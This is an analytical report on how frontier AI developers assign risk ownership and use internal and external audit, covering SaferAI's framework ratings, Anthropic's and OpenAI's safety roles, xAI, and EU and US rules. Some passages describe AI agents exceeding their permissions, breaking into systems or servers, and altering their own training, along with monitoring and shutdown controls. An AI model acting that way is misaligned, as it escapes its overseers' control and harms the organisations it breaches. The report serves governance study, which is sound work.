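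Auditors could also check whether the company follows its frontier safety framework in substance or only as a formality. Whether they do depends on what the board asks them to examine. Microsoft's framework mentions "independent internal audit", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds it unclear whether the auditors would review how well the controls work or only whether staff followed procedure. A review of procedure alone could miss a gap, because staff can fully follow a procedure that leaves out a risk.

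Employees could also bring their concerns to the auditors, although Schuett notes that this is not a typical role for internal audit. This could especially help with risks that nobody owns, because auditors can report such a risk to the board without making the engineer who raised it responsible for it.

### Models, systems and governance

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), compares audits of the model, the technical and human systems around it, and governance (who makes decisions and who oversees them).

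| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the filter still block dangerous answers when someone tries to trick it? | High | High | Fast |
| Systems | Would staff notice misuse and contain it? | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Who can stop a launch, and do they get the right information? | Low | Low | Slowly |
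| All three together | Do decisions reflect what the model can do and how well the controls work? | High | Medium | Slowly |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are sensible. Model audits need scarce specialists, and a new way of tricking the model can make the findings obsolete. Governance audits rely mostly on interviews and documents.

A governance audit is therefore the easiest way to find a risk that has no owner or two owners. It is less reliable for finding owners who can't manage their risks, because documents may give them authority that they lack in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known weaknesses unpatched and attackers exploited them. Auditors who read only the policies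 might have been satisfied. To find the problem, they would have had to pick a known weakness and check whether anyone had fixed it.

Findings about ownership may also become outdated faster than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues point out that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can disrupt established reporting lines. At a company growing that quickly, several owners named in a January audit could have changed jobs by June.

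### Who should do the auditing?

A common objection is that auditors don't understand AI. Schuett accepts that few people have experience in both fields, since internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, and suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. The objection is weaker for questions of ownership, because an auditor doesn't need to know machine learning to notice that two managers each name the other as the owner of a risk. The auditor would still need a specialist to judge whether the owner's tests are any good.

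A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or split the work between the two. In-house auditors know the company and can review secret material without it leaving the company. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and an auditor who came from the safety team might have to assess controls she helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a waiting period before such an auditor reviews her former team's work.

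An outside firm can start quickly and has seen how other companies work. But it knows less than an internal team about how the developer operates, and the developer has to share more secrets with it. The firm may also hesitate to criticise a client that buys its consulting services.

In a shared arrangement, the company keeps its own head of audit and brings in specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues think this offers the best balance of independence, expertise and security. They warn that it can make it unclear who owns the findings and who must make sure the company acts on them, so a badly organised audit team could develop the same kind of gap it is looking for. A company can change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

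None of these arrangements guarantees that auditors will stand up to executives. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. A chief executive might praise a "constructive" head of audit in front of the board, or be slow to answer a difficult one. The board can make this harder by asking the head of audit in private meetings which requests for information executives refused or delayed.

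### How often should auditors look?

Auditors usually review high-risk subjects once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so about three releases could pass between audits. This supports the objection that auditors arrive too late.

A company could audit its riskiest areas every three or six months. But each audit takes time from the people under review, who are often the same few safety researchers and engineers. Gomez and colleagues would audit this often only in the highest-risk areas and after serious incidents. They also describe rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give less certainty than a full audit. A rapid review could fit between two releases.

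Continuous auditing is faster still, because software checks the controls all the time. For instance, it can compare every account that can reach an unreleased model with the list of people who have approval. This requires a large investment, and somebody has to check the software. Continuous auditing is also better suited to access records than to questions such as whether a manager feels able to say no.

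Auditors can update the audit plan, the list of subjects they intend to examine, more often than they carry out audits, because updating it mainly takes the head of audit's time. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which humans closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Auditors following a plan from that summer could have been examining the wrong subjects by winter. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates, such as quarterly ones, the minimum for a frontier developer.

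### How much should auditors see?

Auditors normally have a right to all the information they need. At an AI developer, this could include model weights, which thieves or hostile governments would want. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) divides the information auditors need into four kinds, and Gomez and colleagues adopt this division for internal audit.

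Suppose auditors want to know who controls access to an unreleased model. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows that the head of infrastructure does. Procedural information, such as a written procedure, shows that she must approve each user. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records. In an interview, an engineer explains that people in a hurry ask a colleague to let them in. Technical information, such as system logs, shows that she never approved 40 of the 300 accounts with access.

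Gomez and colleagues cite the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors who looked at operations found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Auditors who checked only the written procedures would have reported that the risk had an owner with a suitable control. Gomez and colleagues also say that if a company withholds technical information, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

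Security is a serious objection to sharing model weights but a much weaker one to sharing organisation charts, and auditors can answer most questions about ownership with little of the most sensitive material. In the example, they need the access logs but not the weights. When auditors need more, companies can limit which of them see it, for how long and in what setting. For instance, specialists can examine files in a "clean room", an isolated environment that prevents them from copying the files out. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, temporary access to two models' hidden reasoning and limited how fast Apollo could query it.

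### An audit of models in internal use

Developers often let their staff use a new model for weeks or months before releasing it, so tests tied to the release date come too late for this period. In the earlier worked example, two teams at a developer claimed the risk of agents exceeding their permissions in internal use. Gomez and colleagues describe five stages of audit planning, adapted from the IIA's standards, which that developer's auditors could apply as follows.

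To understand the company, the auditors read its strategy, board papers and safety framework. They notice that the framework sets conditions for releasing a model but doesn't name anyone who must approve staff use of the model.

To identify and assess risks, the auditors turn to the risk register. In a sample register by Gomez and colleagues, misuse of an unreleased model by insiders has a rating of 8, the lowest of five risks, and the column for its last assessment is blank. Auditors who went by rating would reach it last, although nobody has checked whether the rating is right. This is a weakness of planning audits by risk. Setting aside some audit time each year for low-rated risks that nobody has assessed would help.

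Internal auditors can look for gaps by tracing how harm might occur and listing the controls that should be in place, along with who is supposed to run each one. For example, an agent might get access to the company's code, go beyond its task and break into another system. The controls should include a test of the model before staff use it, an approval, limits on the agent's permissions, a monitor and someone who can shut the agent down. Each of these could be audited. The auditors might find that two people are listed as running the approval and that nobody is listed for the monitor.

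The head of audit writes a plan to examine the approval and the monitor in the next quarter, and the board agrees. The head of research complains that this will slow her team down. She is probably right, and Schuett doesn't deny that auditing adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the model by further weeks or months. He also points out that haste can be expensive, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But auditors who examined Alphabet's risk management might not have caught a chatbot's factual error. The audit proposed here needn't delay a release, because the auditors can study models that staff are already using.

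The auditors check whether each control is well designed and whether it works in practice. They look at the last 12 models that staff used before release. Both teams reviewed five of them, only one team reviewed four, and neither reviewed the other three. Each team had assumed the other was handling those three. The auditors recommend that the chief technology officer name one owner with the power to shut agents down.

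In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, the owner is the person who must fix the problem the auditors found. That job ends when the problem is fixed, but someone has to own the risk for as long as staff use unreleased models. An audit report should name both people, or the company may close the finding and still have a gap. After the next internal launch, the auditors should check whether the new risk owner approved it.

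### What outside auditors add

Outsiders have less to fear from the chief executive and may be more believable to the public. Staff sometimes tell outsiders about problems they haven't mentioned to senior managers, according to research cited by Homewood and colleagues, though staff may also censor themselves in front of strangers.

But outsiders have usually seen much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any member of the public. The evaluators mainly studied what models could do or tended to do, and paid comparatively little attention to how companies managed risk.

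Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of outside audit. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months, covers one system and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes months, might cost $1 million or more, and includes records of decisions and interviews with staff from several departments. The two highest involve continuous access over years and could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible as of January 2026. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are loose estimates.

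An audit at the lowest level would probably miss the problem with internal use. One such mistake is called "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve a company's best-known product while staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. Their conclusion about the product can be correct and still give a false impression of the company. At the second level, interviews and decision records could reveal the two teams' misunderstanding if the auditors happened to examine internal use. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can't even judge how far to trust the documents they receive without knowing who is responsible for what.

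What outside reviewers find also depends on the question they are asked. Homewood and colleagues separate reviews of whether a company follows its safety framework from reviews of whether the framework is adequate. If the framework doesn't cover internal use, a company could pass the compliance review even though nobody owns the risks from that use. Internal auditors with a broad mandate could still find this gap.

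Outside auditors aren't automatically independent either, because they may depend on a developer for access, fees and future work. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer should pay the auditors.

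Schuett wants developers to use both internal and external auditors, partly because external auditors can compensate when executives have too much influence over the internal team. He also warns that a board may tire of receiving many unconnected reports, and that both auditors can overlook the same risk. For example, the internal team might not check a new model for dangerous abilities because an outside evaluator is doing so, while the evaluator tests only the public version and assumes that the internal team has checked the version staff use.

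To prevent this, Schuett recommends that auditors use the same terms and lists of risks, exchange information and combine their reports where possible. The head of audit could also ask each outside reviewer for a list of what they left out and check whether anyone else covered it.

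## Who owns risk at AI developers today?

Public evidence about who owns risk at AI developers comes mainly from the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, examined twelve of these frameworks in detail. Only Microsoft's framework explicitly designated risk owners.

### What twelve frameworks promise

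The study covers Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All of them had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, made the same promise but had not published one when SaferAI did the study.

SaferAI derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grouped them into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% if its coverage is partial with few details, 75% if its coverage is substantially detailed, and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. Definite commitments score higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher scored governance, and two others then reviewed all the scores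 for consistency.

The median score for governance was 20%, with Cohere lowest at 7% and Anthropic highest at 49%. A company that copied the best framework on every governance criterion would score 75%, which is 55 points above the median and the largest such gap in any of the four areas. SaferAI suggests that better governance is a matter of adopting methods that banks and airlines already have, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

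| What the framework should describe | Median | Highest | Company with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner for every key risk | 10% | 75% | Microsoft |
| A management committee for risk | 0% | 90% | G42 |
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | Anthropic |
| A central function that coordinates risk management | 0% | 50% | NVIDIA |
| Internal audit of AI risks | 0% | 50% | Microsoft |

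The companies did much better on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. But nine frameworks scored 0% on finding previously unknown risks before release, and none scored more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for adding new kinds of risk, but SaferAI found no such commitment in the later version.

The overall governance score depends little on risk ownership. Risk ownership makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which makes up a quarter of the governance score, so it counts for one sixteenth of the total. Microsoft's 75% for risk owners accounts for only 4.7 points of its 25% governance score. A company that had no risk owners and then described one for every key risk would gain about six points.

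The 75% ceiling combines best practices from several companies, including G42's risk committee, Anthropic's risk officer, and OpenAI's advisory group and board committee. A developer that set up all of these roles and committees could score highly without settling which of them has the final say, so the same risk could have two owners.

SaferAI scored published documents, so its results don't reflect unpublished procedures or show whether companies keep their promises. Meta and Amazon, for example, scored 0% for internal audit because their frameworks give auditors no role, but the companies may still have auditors. The study also doesn't test whether the practices in a framework are effective, so a company whose risk owner has no time for the job could score the same as one whose owner does it well.

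Some of the best promises came from companies with less advanced models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. G42, an Emirati company, described a risk committee of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. SaferAI notes that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. It also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance.

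### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, checks whether the work has enough resources, interprets the policy, and handles reports of violations. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

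Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on its models and safeguards, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop and deploy models. Schuett warns against dividing final responsibility between executives, and the policy's governance rules don't cover disagreements between these two. The chief executive would probably prevail, but the officer's duty to approve decisions could also be read as a veto.

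SaferAI couldn't tell whether the officer belongs to the first line or the second. Approving deployments is first-line work, while overseeing compliance with a policy is typical of the second. An officer who is also chief science officer has plenty of expertise and authority but may have to judge his own researchers' work.

#### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now commits to delays for its most capable models when it has a significant lead or when all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Dropping the earlier commitment may weaken the officer's position. Under the old policy, an officer who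 wanted to stop could point to a missing safeguard and a rule, but now the officer may have to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, normally learn of the two executives' decision after the executives have approved the Risk Report. Both bodies must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

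Suppose an Anthropic model could help someone make a chemical weapon. If executives want to release it because a competitor's model already gives similar help, they need approval from the board and the trust. If they conclude that Anthropic's safeguards make the risk acceptable, they only have to inform the board and the trust. The rule adds oversight when the company would be accepting a high level of danger, but it also gives executives a reason to prefer the argument that needs fewer approvals.

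Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the trust some power to check the executives. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic must also have a report reviewed if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits important information. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish their disagreements, but the policy doesn't let them block a release.

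Employees can also report suspected violations anonymously, either to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Under the July version, it promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. It says some information is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate widely.

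About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

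A disclosure from October 2024 gives a little evidence of how Anthropic's checks work in practice. Anthropic said that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the risk was minimal. The disclosure suggests that somebody was comparing the company's conduct with its policy, though a late test is easier to admit than a bad decision to release a model.

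### Who can stop a model at OpenAI?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions and is responsible for accepting any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can object only if someone asks for its opinion or it learns of the decision in time. The term "leadership" is also too vague for an engineer to know whose approval is needed. SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework 90% for the advisory group but only 10% for risk owners and 0% for an executive risk officer.

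The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from these leaders, reverse their decisions and order a different course of action. When OpenAI (2024) formed the committee, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he could have reviewed decisions he was responsible for as an executive. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance, among other changes, and OpenAI adopted the recommendations.

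Zico Kolter now chairs the committee, which is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees safety across the company the foundation controls. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, is joining the committee and will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. His experience should help the committee ask better questions, but the committee can only reverse decisions it hears about.

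#### The head of preparedness

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the Preparedness team was responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting severe risks, and for reporting regularly to the advisory group. The team's head was perhaps the closest OpenAI had to an owner of the risk management process, and that post has changed hands several times.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the job of head of preparedness at OpenAI to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI was advertising the job in December 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025). On 3 February 2026, Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would fill it, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026).

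Scandinaro led the team for about five months and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI didn't mention a new head of preparedness in its statement, so the post may be vacant or the company may have merged it with Jain's.

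Jain's job was also new. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported plans for her to replace Johannes Heidecke on an interim basis. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

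He may be right that closeness helps. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Assigning an owner to each subject also resembles what AI Frontiers recommends. But combining safety with research puts more of the second line under managers whose job is to produce models, which may make those managers harder to challenge.

Dividing the work by subject also means someone needs to look across subjects. In the Hugging Face breach, different groups at OpenAI saw parts of the problem and nobody put them together in time. If the cybersecurity lead sees a model breaking into a server and the self-improvement lead sees it altering its own training, Jain is in the best position to connect the two, provided both leads tell her and she has the time and authority to act.

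OpenAI has dissolved other safety teams. According to TNW, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Reassigning a team's members doesn't by itself give each of its duties a new owner. A researcher who used to watch for unfamiliar risks may stop doing so after joining the biology group, even though nobody decided the task was unnecessary.

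#### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI changed some of its arrangements after the Hugging Face breach. Alerts covered by its new 30-minute rule for pausing work go to the safety, security and research teams, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Sending the alert to three teams makes it more likely that someone with the right expertise will see it, but it could also lead each team to wait for the other two, as in the bystander experiment. Pausing by default helps, but someone still has to pause the run. The safest version of the rule would name one person on each shift who must stop the run when the 30 minutes are over, while the other teams help investigate.

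The new rules also require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. The company estimates monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. An owner who depends on the monitors therefore needs a budget to run them as well as permission to use them.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop work. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and, in August, was still holding back its largest planned training run. According to TNW, the company had not said who made the August decision to slow down, so outsiders don't know whether a designated risk owner made it or the chief executive had to step in.

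In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. It has a section on allocating responsibility for risk management, so the 10% that SaferAI gave the older Preparedness Framework for risk owners may be out of date. OpenAI also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

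The table below summarises what SaferAI found in three other large developers' 2025 frameworks. The companies may have changed their arrangements since.

| Developer | Who decides | Who may object | Who can overrule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | No defined role | No defined role for the board | Governance bodies without names |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Staff, through protected reporting channels | Little detail on the board | Internal audit, with an unclear scope |
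| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts, where relevant | No defined role for the board | No defined audit role |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced their names with the vaguer phrase in the table. The councils may still meet, but a reader of the newer version can't tell which of them would decide about a particular model. Even the older version didn't identify a person responsible for each risk.

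Google DeepMind's governance score of 12% is surprisingly low for part of such a large company. SaferAI suggests that established companies may not have described their existing governance in their frameworks, or that AI needs different governance from other businesses. If the first explanation is right, the score is a poor guide to how the company works, but an employee who consulted the framework still wouldn't learn whom to call.

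Microsoft's framework is the clearest about who owns risk, because it assigns authority over risk to designated senior executives. It is much weaker on how their decisions get challenged. SaferAI gave it 0% for having people with a defined role in challenging management and 0% for escalation procedures after an incident. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer might be meant to challenge management, but the framework doesn't define the job clearly. A risk owner's mistake could therefore go unchallenged until internal auditors examine the decision.

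Meta's framework, by contrast, scored 10% for risk owners and 0% for an executive risk officer. But Meta published unusually concrete accounts of how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, and promised workshops to look for new dangers after a model's release. Under the framework, Meta's staff would have to design a test for any new danger a workshop identified, but they would have little help finding someone to own it. The process for adding new dangers also starts only when a model can carry out an entire harmful scenario, so a model that helps with most of one might not trigger it.

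### xAI and the Grok images

Around the turn of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. xAI had published a risk management framework in August 2025, and SaferAI gave the framework 25% for risk owners. That score was above the median, and meant that xAI had shown some evidence of thinking about ownership but provided few details. The framework scored only 10% for its rules on go-ahead decisions and 0% for reporting on risk to senior management.

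xAI's framework may not have covered sexualised images. The dangers SaferAI quotes from it are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and people losing control of advanced AI. xAI could have appointed a good owner for each of these and still had nobody in charge of sexualised images. It could also have had an owner for them elsewhere, such as on the team that built the image generator, because a company doesn't have to list every risk in its frontier safety framework.

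The images show that xAI's controls didn't prevent the harm, but not why. Perhaps nobody owned the risk, and the people who built the image generator and the people who moderated its output each relied on the other to handle it. An owner might have asked for stricter limits but lacked the power to impose them. Or somebody with full authority might have known what Grok could do and accepted the risk, in which case the risk had an owner who made a terrible decision.

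SaferAI's findings can't show which of these happened, because they concern a document that predates the incident and don't identify any individual. To find out, an investigator would need to know who approved the image feature, what tests that person had seen, who could switch the feature off, and when they first heard about the images. The framework would be useful mainly as a list of promises to compare with the answers.

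xAI's record on risks that its framework did cover gives a more direct comparison between paper and practice. The company had committed to sharing evaluation results, but according to SaferAI it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft framework from February had also included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August.

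The same revision weakened other promises. The February draft committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain situations. In August, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It also wrote that it may temporarily shut down a system that poses a serious and unjustifiable risk. This wording would have given a risk owner little support for shutting down Grok, because "may" also permits the company to do nothing.

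xAI scored 75% for protecting employees who speak up, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This protection gives staff a way to raise concerns that managers ignore. But it is a poor substitute for a risk owner, because it works only after an employee has noticed the danger and decided to go outside the normal chain of command.

### Why independent ratings disagree

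Other organisations have rated these developers differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also rates developers' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also placed Google DeepMind above Meta.

The ratings differ mostly because they measure different things. SaferAI read only the frameworks, where Meta made firmer commitments and Google DeepMind often wrote that it "may" do something. The edition of the AI Safety Index that SaferAI used for comparison had 33 indicators in six areas, and ratings of this kind also count safety research and reports on individual models. A company can publish excellent research and still be vague about who may stop a launch, so a good overall grade is weak evidence that its risks have owners.

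The ratings agree more on the narrower question of authority. The Future of Life Institute noted unclear authority in its Summer 2026 index, which is close to what SaferAI had found in the 2025 documents. But the two organisations read many of the same kinds of public statement, so their agreement doesn't confirm how the companies work internally. Raters could learn more about this by asking each developer when a risk owner last delayed a release, who that person was, and whether anybody overruled them.

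## What do laws and codes require developers to assign?

Lawmakers can require a developer to say who owns a risk, whereas a rating organisation can only ask. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest, because it describes four responsibilities for risk and gives examples of who should hold each. Laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers publish how they govern themselves, but largely let them decide who is in charge.

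### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to create systemic risk. It presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. These companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a web edition of the part of the code that covers severe risks. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties.

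Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply with the Act in other ways. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it doesn't have to organise itself as the code suggests.

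The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the overview, the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information, getting access to a model or recalling it. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 covers the first requirement, and the table below lists its four responsibilities next to the matching roles in the three lines model.

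| Responsibility | What it involves | The code's examples of who could hold it | Three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A risk committee or audit committee of the board | Board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of Research or Head of Product, with managers of particular research areas or products below them | First line |
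| Support and monitoring | Helping with and monitoring risk management, including conducting risk assessments | Chief Risk Officer, or Vice President, Safety & Security Framework | Second line |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | Chief Audit Executive or Head of Internal Audit | Third line |

Under the code, a company is presumed to have fulfilled the measure if it follows all four descriptions, as appropriate for its risks. It can divide the work differently, but then it can't rely on that presumption.

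The scheme is very close to Schuett's proposal. The executive in charge of support and monitoring, the second line, must not also be responsible for activities that may create systemic risk, such as research and product development. Anthropic chose its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer, which doesn't fit this rule if he is supposed to be the monitor. If he is a risk owner, Anthropic needs another executive to monitor him. The same question arises at OpenAI, which planned to have its safety teams report to a vice president of research and safety.

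The code's ownership requirements are looser. It allows several executives to own systemic risk, so a head of research and a head of product could share it, which Schuett advises against. It also doesn't require an owner for each risk. A developer could make its head of research responsible for systemic risk as a whole without noticing that nobody below her works on manipulation.

Risk assessments could also be left undone. The code's definition of ownership includes managing the processes for assessing risk, but its description of support and monitoring includes conducting the assessments. Both assignments are reasonable, but a developer that copied the wording into its own policy could end up with a product team waiting for the risk team's assessment while the risk team waits for the product team to arrange one.

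#### Resources and culture

Measure 8.2 is meant to ensure that risk owners can do their job. Under it, the company's management bodies should oversee whether the people with responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is sensible because automated monitors need a lot of it. Information matters too, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

The measure's list of resources doesn't include the authority to stop work. A head of research probably has that authority already, but the managers who take on parts of her responsibility may not. Suppose she makes a manager responsible for the risks of a new coding agent and gives him six engineers and a large computing budget. He then has every resource on the list but can't postpone the launch.

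Measure 8.3 calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. In its examples, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and nobody retaliates against employees who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Another example is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey could reveal fear of managers, but it may miss an engineer who doesn't ask who owns a risk because she expects to be given the job. The company could add a question about whether staff hold back for that reason.

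#### Lighter rules for small firms

Small and medium-sized companies may give oversight to one board member instead of a committee. They still need an executive who supports and monitors risk management, but the code doesn't repeat the rule that this person must stay out of research and product development. They can have the board assess their arrangements periodically instead of setting up internal audit.

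A company of 30 people could hardly do more, but the person who trains the model may then also monitor its risks, with only a part-time board to notice mistakes. Few small companies could train a model this advanced when the code came out. But the drafters warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, so more small companies could be covered unless the Commission raises the threshold.

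### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under the code, whoever owns systemic risk also manages the response to serious incidents. The developer must send a first report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and to national authorities where applicable. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

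The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough for a report. It may be hard to say when a company with thousands of employees becomes aware of something. At OpenAI, for example, news of the agents' message board hadn't reached the leaders of the July response. The code describes information about a developing incident as "often dispersed" and calls for companies to set up ways of tracking it beforehand.

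OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. If the code had applied and the incident had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a first report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to European regulators. The reporting rules in the code and in the three American state laws don't require a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into, though data protection law may in some cases. A developer could still meet every deadline in the code without putting anyone in charge of telling the victims.

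The final report could supply some of what is missing from companies' public accounts of incidents. It must include an analysis of the root cause, including any failure of the measures meant to reduce the risk. The code's glossary includes governance, and specifically Commitment 8, among these measures. If unclear ownership contributed to an incident, the developer should arguably report that, although the code doesn't state this explicitly.

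### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that share a "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it.

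| Instrument | Responsible people | Internal governance | Audit | Usual deadline for first incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Example posts for four responsibilities | Responsibilities, resources and culture | Internal, with external assurance as appropriate | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | No named owner | Framework describes the company's practices | None | 15 days |
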